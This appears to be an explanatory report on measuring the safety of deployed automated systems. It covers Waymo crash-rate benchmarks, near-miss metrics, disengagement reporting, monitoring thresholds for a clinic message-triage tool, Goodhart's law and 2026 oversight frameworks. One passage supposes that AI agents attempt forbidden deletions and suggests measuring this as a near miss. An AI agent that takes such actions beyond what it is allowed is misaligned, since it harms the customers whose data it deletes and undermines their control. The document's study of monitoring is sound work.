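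Teoh and colleagues adjusted the incident count for the automated cars instead. They reduced 1,692 reports to 977 separate incidents, excluded those that did not qualify, and read the remaining 736. For each, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. Only 22% met or might have met that standard. The judgement is subjective, but at least two of the three researchers had to agree, and they counted uncertain cases as reportable.

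Crash rates for human drivers and driverless cars must also use the same unit, either crashes or crashed vehicles. If two human drivers collide after driving 100 miles each, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one crash in 100. A driverless car that crashes once in 100 miles has the same record as either driver, but it looks twice as bad when compared with one crash per 200 miles. Waymo avoids this mistake by counting crashed vehicles for both. Nationally, the human rate in 2022 was 1.9 crashes per million miles, or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

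The choice of human benchmark still makes a large difference. For San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues give a human rate of 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo gives 6.71. The adjustment for unreported injuries explains a factor of about 1.5. Much of the rest probably comes from geography, because Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, while Waymo concentrates on the busier streets its cars use. Waymo's cars had 76% fewer injury crashes per mile than the Teoh benchmark and 90% fewer than Waymo's own.

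Results for single cities can be much less certain. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's overall crash rate was 35% lower than that of human drivers in San Francisco and 3% higher in Austin. The Austin rate is based on two crashes in about 560,000 miles. Its 95% interval runs from 0.4 to 13 crashes per million miles, which includes the human rate of 3.5, so it is not evidence that Waymo's cars did worse there.

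#### Objections

About half of the Waymo cars in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted had nobody inside, so fewer people could be hurt. Jang's preprint on automated driving systems (ADS), *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), estimates the effect. Someone was injured in 28% of the more serious driverless crashes and 66% of comparable human ones. The share was 44% when the driverless car had passengers, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the difference between driverless and human crashes. Teoh and colleagues say that having fewer people at risk is a real benefit, but it isn't evidence of better driving, and empty cars also add traffic.

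Some critics object that Waymo has driven too few miles to judge its effect on deaths. When Waymo was giving about 50,000 paid rides a week, Koopman estimated in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that it would need perhaps 20 years without a fatality to show that it was no worse than an average driver. That estimate is out of date because the fleet has grown much faster than it assumed, but his point still holds. A 95% reduction in serious injuries suggests that deaths have probably fallen too, but it doesn't measure them. Analysts cited by Quartz add that the cars drive only on mapped urban roads, so the results may not carry over to new places.

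The average human driver is also an easy standard to beat, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. A rate for sober, attentive drivers would be a harder test, but nobody records how many miles they drive. Insurance claims are a partial substitute. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles in which property-damage claims were 88% lower than for drivers in general and injury claims were 92% lower. Compared with drivers of the newest cars, the reductions were 86% and 90%. The reinsurer Swiss Re did the study with Waymo, so the study is not fully independent.

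A common complaint has been that analyses of Waymo's safety record aren't independent. In The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*, an interviewee who defends the record says the analysis would be more credible from someone else, but that "no one else has picked up the baton". The IIHS study has since provided part of that outside analysis. Schneier, in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, quotes an objection that applies whatever the crash rate is. The objection is that a drug company can't excuse deaths in a trial by saying that patients would have died of cancer anyway, and that the people who share a road with a test car never agreed to take part.

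The evidence is strong that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the streets where Waymo operates. Different researchers made different adjustments and reached similar results, and no plausible correction removes the difference.

### Comparing companies that publish no mileage

Jang compares the mix of crashes instead of their frequency. This requires no mileage data, so it can cover every company that files federal reports. Single-vehicle crashes made up a smaller share of driverless cars' crashes than of human drivers' crashes, 0.19 to 0.56 times as large depending on which crashes counted as reportable. For crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path, the share was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large. The turning result is less certain because a language model sorted the crashes from companies' written accounts and matched the official codes only 74% of the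 time. The single-vehicle result held up when Jang corrected for the model's errors.

The mix of crash types can't show which company is safer, because a company's share of single-vehicle crashes would also fall if its cars hit other vehicles more often.

Jang also found problems in the federal data that would distort a rate. Cruise, a former competitor of Waymo, recorded its driverless cars as having a remote operator, while Waymo recorded no operator. A researcher who selects only crashes with no operator gets 455 Waymo incidents and one from another company. Towing is also a poor sign of a serious crash, because companies tow cars that cannot resume driving on their own even when the damage is slight. Only the automated car was towed in 791 crashes, compared with 159 in which the other vehicle was.

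On 16 June 2025, NHTSA raised the minimum damage for a crash report. Comparisons of total reported crashes before and after that date will therefore reflect the new rule as well as any change in safety.

Teoh and colleagues recommend that NHTSA require every company to report its mileage by month, place and type of operation. They also want standard codes for damage and injuries, because reading every account by hand will become impossible as fleets grow.

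### Whether near misses predict harm

Near misses are more common than incidents, so their rates are more precise. Near-miss rates are a useful substitute for incident rates only if fewer near misses mean less harm.

In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, claimed that for every major injury at work there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents without injury. Safety managers took this to mean that preventing small accidents would prevent a proportional number of large ones.

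Nobody can check the ratio, because Heinrich's records have not survived. The ratio also can't be the same for every hazard, since a fall from a roof is much more likely to cause harm than a stumble. More importantly, minor and major accidents often have different causes. Injury figures at BP's refinery in Texas City were improving before an explosion killed 15 workers in 2005. Those figures covered accidents such as cut hands but not conditions such as the pressure in a tower, and an independent panel concluded that BP had mistaken them for evidence that it was controlling the risk of explosions.

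The same problem arises with vehicles. In about 41% of the collisions Waymo reported, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mile per hour. A car that scrapes fewer bumpers while parking may be no less likely to hit a pedestrian at speed. A near miss is informative about a particular harm when the same chain of failures could have led to that harm and only the last barrier, or luck, prevented it.

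#### Time to collision

Traffic engineers have for decades measured *conflicts*, moments when road users would collide if neither changed course or speed. The usual measure is time to collision, the gap between the road users divided by the speed at which it is closing. If a car travelling at 15 metres a second is 20 metres behind one travelling at 5, the time to collision is 2 seconds. Researchers often count an event as a conflict when the time to collision falls below about 1.5 seconds.

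Time to collision misses some dangers. A car following two metres behind another at the same speed has an infinite time to collision, because the gap isn't closing. The measure also doesn't account for how bad the collision would be, so a near miss with a pedestrian and one with a lorry can have the same value.

There is some evidence that near-crashes predict crashes. Guo, Klauer and colleagues (2010) analysed recordings from 100 cars fitted with cameras and sensors, which captured 69 crashes and 761 near-crashes. Crashes and near-crashes tended to occur together and appeared to have similar causes, although estimates based on near-crashes understated the risk from factors such as distraction. Most of the crashes were minor, so the study provides much stronger support for predicting ordinary collisions than for predicting deaths.

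#### Extrapolating from the worst near misses

Analysts can also estimate collision rates from near misses using extreme value theory, which engineers use to estimate the height of rare floods. They take only the closest calls, fit a curve to how quickly these become rarer as the time margin shrinks, and extend the curve to zero seconds, where a near miss becomes a collision.

As a simplified example, suppose a fleet has 1,000 encounters per million miles with a time to collision below 2 seconds, 200 below 1.5 seconds and 40 below 1 second. The number falls by a factor of five each time the threshold drops by half a second. Assuming that pattern continues, the operator can estimate, before any crash occurs, that there will be 8 encounters below half a second and 1.6 collisions per million miles.

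The method's weakness is that it assumes the pattern continues. If emergency braking becomes effective only below 1 second and the factor there is ten instead of five, the fleet will have 0.4 collisions per million miles, a quarter of the estimate. The first three counts would be the same in both cases. The choice of measure also matters. Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson (2017) applied the theory to driving data and found that different measures of closeness led to very different conclusions about safety. An evaluator should therefore test the method on crashes that are common enough to count before using it to estimate deaths.

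#### Disengagements

A disengagement occurs when a test car's automated driving stops and the human driver takes over. California required companies to report disengagements each year, and journalists ranked the companies by miles per disengagement.

Companies testing self-driving cars had considerable freedom to decide which driver takeovers to report. Apple at first counted nearly all of them, at a rate of about one per mile. In mid-2018 it began counting only those it considered important, and its reported rate fell to about one per 2,000 miles. Because the counting rule had changed, the lower rate did not mean that the cars had improved two-thousandfold.

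Even when companies define disengagements the same way, one that tests on quiet suburban roads will have fewer of them than one that tests in central San Francisco. Ranking companies by disengagements also gave them a reason to discourage drivers from taking over, although the driver was the main barrier against a crash. A company can still learn from its own disengagements if it keeps the definition, routes and instructions to drivers constant.

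#### Outside vehicles

Evidence from other fields is thinner. Howell and colleagues (2015) compared English hospitals and found no association between how many safety incidents a hospital reported and its death rate, so nobody should use the number of reports to rank hospitals. Near misses in hospitals may still be informative, because a hospital with many reports may have either more dangerous wards or staff who are more willing to report.

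There seem to be no studies comparable to the traffic ones for chat services and AI agents, so treating an agent's blocked actions as a forecast of harm is still a guess. A company that runs agents for many customers could test this by recording how often each customer's agents attempted a forbidden deletion in one quarter, and how often they deleted something they shouldn't have in the next. It would need to compare rates per run, because customers who use agents more would tend to have higher raw counts of both near misses and incidents, even if one didn't predict the other.

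## Combining the indicators into a judgement

After collecting these indicators, an evaluator has to recommend whether the operator should keep the system as it is, retune it (for example, by changing an alert threshold), restrict it to certain users, cases or hours, or withdraw it.

Sometimes one indicator is enough for a judgement. In April 2020, less than a month after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off its sepsis alerts because nurses reported getting too many. Michigan Medicine reports that across 24 hospitals, daily alerts rose 43% while patient numbers fell 35%, resulting in 2.2 times as many alerts per patient.

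More often, some indicators improve while others get worse, and supporters and critics of the system can each quote the figures that suit them. Such selective quoting is harder if the operator has written down in advance what would count as failure, but few operators seem to do so. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, cite a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had a plan for monitoring after release.

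### What to settle before launch

Suppose a group of clinics plans to use software that labels patients' messages as urgent or routine. Nurses will answer the urgent ones first and can change any label.

The clinics first need a baseline from before launch, because afterwards the labels will affect the order in which nurses work. For a month before launch, the software labels every message but nurses don't see the labels. Staff then check a random 2,000 messages from that month and find 24 urgent ones that waited more than four hours for an answer. After launch, the software has to bring that number down.

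They also need an *alert budget*, a limit on how many alerts each responder should receive. The clinics get about 1,100 messages a day and have ten nurses on duty. If each nurse can spare two hours for urgent messages and each message takes five minutes, the budget is 24 messages per nurse per shift. In the silent month, the software labelled 20% of messages as urgent, or 22 per nurse, just within the budget.

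No single alert budget suits every system. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* describes the COMPOSER sepsis alert, which produced only 1.65 alerts per nurse per month. Nurses closed about 6% of these without acknowledging them. Sepsis mortality was 9.5%, compared with 11.4% predicted from earlier trends (95% interval 9.8% to 13.0%). A system with few alerts may therefore still help patients, although this was not a randomised comparison.

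Next, the clinics set trigger thresholds. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends separate thresholds for a warning and a stop. In this plan, a warning requires an investigation within a week, and after a stop, nurses go back to answering messages without the labels.

| Indicator | Warning | Stop |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent messages that waited over four hours, in a random 2,000 each quarter | 30 | 36 |
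| Urgent labels per nurse per shift, averaged over a week | 25 | 40 |
| Deaths or permanent injuries to which a wrong label contributed | – | 1 |

If the software made no difference and the true average stayed at 24, the sample would still reach 30 by chance in about 13% of quarters and 36 in about 1%. That seems reasonable, since an unnecessary investigation does much less harm than an unnecessary shutdown. Sidhu and colleagues recommend recalibrating thresholds regularly and after events such as model updates. The clinics should record the reason for any change, or a manager could loosen a threshold whenever the software was about to cross it.

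Finally, one named person must act when an indicator crosses a threshold. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) describes organisations that share responsibility for each model between a clinical lead, a data scientist and an IT professional. All three kinds of expertise are useful, but each person may wait for the others to act. *AI in Long-Term Care* warns of "responsibility without authority". The clinics therefore give the chief nurse the power to suspend the software without permission from the vendor or the manager who bought it, and name a deputy for when she is away.

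An outside evaluator can test these arrangements by asking the people responsible a question from *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026): "What would cause you to shut the AI system down?" If their answers differ, the operator doesn't have a working threshold.

### Two quarters of mixed results

Six months after launch, the clinics' manager receives these figures.

| | First quarter | Second quarter |
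|---|---|---|
| Messages | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Recorded incidents | 20 | 12 |
| Labels that nurses changed | 3% | 2% |
| Median time from discovering a mislabelled urgent message to calling the patient | 50 minutes | 35 minutes |
| Reports from staff | 200 | 140 |
| Reports awaiting review at the end of the quarter | 40 | 80 |

The manager concludes that the software has become safer. The number of messages didn't change, so lower use can't explain the fall in incidents. Chance might explain it, because a fall at least this large would happen about 11% of the time if nothing had changed.

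The backlog of unread reports is a bigger problem. The clinics record an incident only after a reviewer confirms it, and reviewers completed 160 reports in the first quarter but only 100 in the second. They confirmed an incident in 12.5% of the first group and 12% of the second, so recorded incidents fell mainly because reviewers read fewer reports. If the 80 unread reports are similar, they contain about ten more incidents. Sorting all the reports by the quarter they arrived in would then give about 25 incidents in the first quarter and 17 in the second.

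That is still a fall of about a third, but staff reports fell by nearly as much. If staff reported half of all incidents in the first quarter and 35% in the second, about 50 incidents happened in each quarter. Staff may well stop reporting when they hear nothing back, and a reply is less likely when reports go unread for months.

The other two improvements are just as ambiguous. Fewer changed labels can mean better software or less checking, and the response time covers only the mislabelled messages that somebody discovered.

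The incidents' severity also matters. Suppose 17 of the first quarter's incidents had no lasting effect, 3 required extra treatment and none led to a hospital admission, while the second quarter's figures were 8, 2 and 2. With weights of 1, 5 and 25, the total rises from 32 to 68. With weights of 1, 2 and 4, it falls from 23 to 20. The clinics should therefore report the three counts separately and, if they also want a weighted total, set the weights before launch.

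Three checks would show whether patients are safer:

1. **Clear the backlog.** At half an hour each, the 80 reports would take 40 hours. Reviewers should then count incidents by the date they happened.
2. **Check a random 2,000 messages from each quarter.** The plan required this, but the staff who should have done it were busy with the backlog. The clinics still have the messages, so nurses from elsewhere can judge which were urgent without seeing the labels or dates.
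3. **Match emergency visits to messages.** Suppose hospital records link 30 visits in each quarter to a late answer, and staff had reported 15 of them in the first quarter but only 10 in the second. Then reporting has declined and harm has not.

The message sample is the most informative check because it doesn't depend on anyone filing a report. The table shows two possible results for the second quarter, assuming that nurses promptly answer urgent messages that are labelled correctly.

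| Sample of 2,000 messages | Urgent but labelled routine | Corrected by nurses | Left waiting over four hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Second quarter, if the software has improved | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Second quarter, if nurses check less | 40 | 10 | 30 |

With 8 messages left waiting, the clinics can continue and consider extending the software to other sites. With 30, patients are probably worse off than before launch, and the result reaches the warning threshold but not the 36 at which the chief nurse has to stop the software. The software makes as many mistakes as before, so the remedy should address the nurses' checking. For example, the clinics could restrict the software to low-risk patients and have nurses read everyone else's messages without a label. If the sample showed more wrong labels, the clinics could retune the software to label more messages urgent,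 but each nurse has room for only two more per shift.

Until the results are in, it is reasonable to keep using the software where it is already running but not to expand it. The clinics should also add a threshold for the backlog, because their plan let it double without requiring anyone to act.

### What happens when an indicator becomes a target

The manager would have had even more reason to accept the fall from 20 to 12 if a bonus had depended on it. *Goodhart's law*, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is usually summarised as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". People can often improve the number without improving what it was meant to measure. Pairing each target with an indicator that would get worse if someone did this makes the distortion easier to detect.

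| Target | Easy way to meet it | Paired indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Few missed events | Alert on almost everything | Alerts per responder, and PPV |
| Few alerts | Raise the threshold or mute repeats | Missed events in a random sample |
| Few incidents | Discourage reports or delay reviews | Share of independently discovered incidents that staff had reported |
| Few overrides | Press staff to accept outputs quickly | Catch rate on seeded errors |
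| Short response times | Start the clock late, or leave hard cases open | Time from onset, including open cases |
| High closure rate | Choose actions that are quick to finish, such as retraining | Share of actions verified as effective, and recurrence |

Software that labelled every message urgent would score perfectly on missed urgent messages but be useless to the nurses. The scoring in the New York police contract for ShotSpotter had a similar flaw, because false alerts raised the vendor's score.

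The same change in an indicator can reflect a real improvement or a distortion. *Alert to Action* reports that at 14 Ochsner Health hospitals, the share of sepsis alerts that led to action rose from 8.7% in March 2022 to 12.2% in September, while the number of alerts per inpatient day fell. This is an improvement if the hospitals removed only useless alerts. But the share would also rise if they had removed alerts for real cases that are hard to recognise, so an evaluator would also check for missed sepsis.

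Pairing works less well when the same manager controls both indicators in a pair. A manager who discourages reports can also decide which cases the supposedly independent reviewers see. At least one indicator in each pair should therefore come from a random sample or a record that the manager can't influence.

User ratings depend on which results users choose to rate. In *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform*, Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues (2026) report that clinicians at the Montreal Heart Institute gave positive ratings to 78.1% of the AI results they assessed. But the clinicians rated only 14.9% of all results, and they reviewed flagged or disputed cases more often than others. Kadoury and colleagues therefore warn against treating agreement as an unbiased estimate of accuracy. If the hospital rewarded high approval, someone could also raise the approval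 rate by asking for ratings on easy cases.

### Two frameworks from 2026

Most proposed methods for organising these decisions have had little testing. *A testable framework linking diagnostic AI contribution to outcome measurement* (Kirchhoff, Berns and colleagues, 2026) proposes one for clinical AI. Users score a deployment from 1 to 5 on the complexity of its data, the severity of the disease, the difficulty of the clinical question and the degree of AI involvement. A score of 4 or more makes certain measurements mandatory. In the paper's example, a sepsis alert scores 5 for severity and 4 for AI involvement, so the hospital would have to track safety outcomes and overrides and decide in advance when to withdraw the system.

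For systems that raise alerts, Kirchhoff and colleagues recommend setting the alert budget before launch. If alerts keep increasing without a matching increase in clinical action, the hospital should retune the system, redesign the workflow or consider withdrawal. They also recommend breaking down overrides by specialty, ward and seniority. If senior doctors reject most recommendations while junior doctors accept most, the overall override rate could look normal even though the juniors rely on the system too much.

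The framework is a hypothesis. Kirchhoff and colleagues collected no new patient data, and they describe the threshold of 4 as illustrative. They disclose as a possible source of bias that two of them work for a company that develops diagnostic decision-support software. They want others to test whether different raters give the same scores, and whether the four-part score works better than simpler rules, such as one based on severity alone.

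*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the people who supervise a system. Its template sets out who monitors the system, what they can see, what they may do and how they decide. It covers real-time oversight of individual outputs, systemic oversight of trends, and compliance with rules.

The air-traffic example is useful because it shows who has the authority to intervene. Controllers and their supervisors may immediately override an AI recommendation and disable a malfunctioning system, and compliance staff can also suspend a system. Many organisations have a basic backup with just enough functions to land every aircraft safely if the main system becomes unusable. Changes to a system often have to run in simulation for several weeks without an incident before controllers use them. The primary measure of performance is the number and severity of safety incidents,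 and late arrivals are secondary.

This example describes how air traffic control works and is not a trial of the framework. Teams of the paper's own authors completed the template for air traffic, hiring, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. The exercise showed that the template can reveal gaps, such as the risk in the hiring case that two official overseers would each leave a problem to the other. It does not show that organisations using the template have fewer incidents.

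Stanford Health Care already uses a similar method, the framework in Keyes, Callahan and colleagues (2025), *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care*. Each monitoring plan specifies the measures, when to review them, who must act and what they should do. Keyes and colleagues acknowledge that the cost may be a problem for hospitals with fewer resources.

Six Canadian institutions have installed PACS-AI, the platform that Kadoury and colleagues describe, though four use it mainly on past cases. When a model breaches its fairness limits, the platform's rules return it to silent testing and, if the problem persists, restore an earlier version. Kadoury and colleagues report how well the deployment worked and how accurate the models were, but no clinical outcomes.

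Hospitals have shown that they can measure alert burden and run monitoring plans, but the evidence doesn't yet show that alert budgets or stop thresholds reduce harm.

### The dispute over a single score

Managers often want all the indicators combined into one number. The main objection is that a good result on one indicator can then hide a bad result on another.

Data from *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) illustrate the problem. AEGIS is a prototype that decides whether a retrained medical model should replace the one in use. It also raises a separate alarm if the model in use appears to be at risk. The researchers ran it through 11 rounds of sepsis data, numbered 0 to 10, and altered some of the later data to test its decisions. The composite score combines several performance measures and gives extra weight to sensitivity.

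| Round | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUROC | Composite | Decision on the new model | Alarm about the model in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.3% | 93.3% | 0.922 | 0.721 | Approve | No |
| 6 | 80.9% | 88.1% | 0.922 | 0.746 | Approve with conditions | No |
| 7 | 70.2% | 95.0% | 0.922 | 0.716 | Clinical review | No |
| 8 | 69.7% | 95.6% | 0.920 | 0.716 | Approve | Yes |
| 10 | 42.8% | 99.9% | 0.912 | 0.549 | Reject | Yes |

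The composite was highest in round 6, when AEGIS detected that the incoming data had shifted. In that round the model also flagged 11.9% of patients without sepsis, up from 6.7% in round 0, which would matter a good deal to the nurses answering the alerts. Rounds 7 and 8 had the same composite but called for different responses, and the model already in use was at risk only in round 8.

The composite fell sharply in round 10, when the model missed more than half of the sepsis cases. AUROC barely moved, so relying on it alone would have been worse than using the composite.

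AEGIS bases its decisions on more than the composite. It first checks for safety failures and rejects any model with a sensitivity below 65%, however good its other results. It then checks whether performance has fallen too far below the original model's, and then whether the data have shifted. Written rules like these still need checking. AEGIS sent the round 7 model for review because its sensitivity was 2.1 percentage points below the original, more than the permitted 1.5, but it approved the round 8 model, which was 2.6 points below. A hospital should ask why before adopting the rule. Afdideh and colleagues describe the work as a proof of concept with illustrative thresholds.

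Defenders of a single score reply that managers and regulators have to compare systems. A regulator responsible for 200 hospitals can't study a dozen indicators from each, and if hospitals each rely on their own judgement, they will reach different decisions about similar systems. Kirchhoff and colleagues acknowledge that deciding without numerical triggers, though it avoids false precision, may make decisions less consistent and harder to audit.

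Shared definitions and minimum standards can meet most of the need for comparison. *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection* (2026) offers a checklist for software that looks for anomalies in shared health data, with an accountable owner, a minimum standard and a review schedule for each item. For one item, it suggests a PPV of at least 60%, staff triage within two days and a monthly review. A regulator could see which hospitals met each standard, and fast triage couldn't make up for a low PPV.

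A composite score can still help a regulator choose which hospitals to inspect first, provided the regulator also inspects some at random. But a good score shouldn't be enough to clear an AI system. Air traffic control is right to keep safety and punctuality separate, because on-time landings can't make up for a collision.
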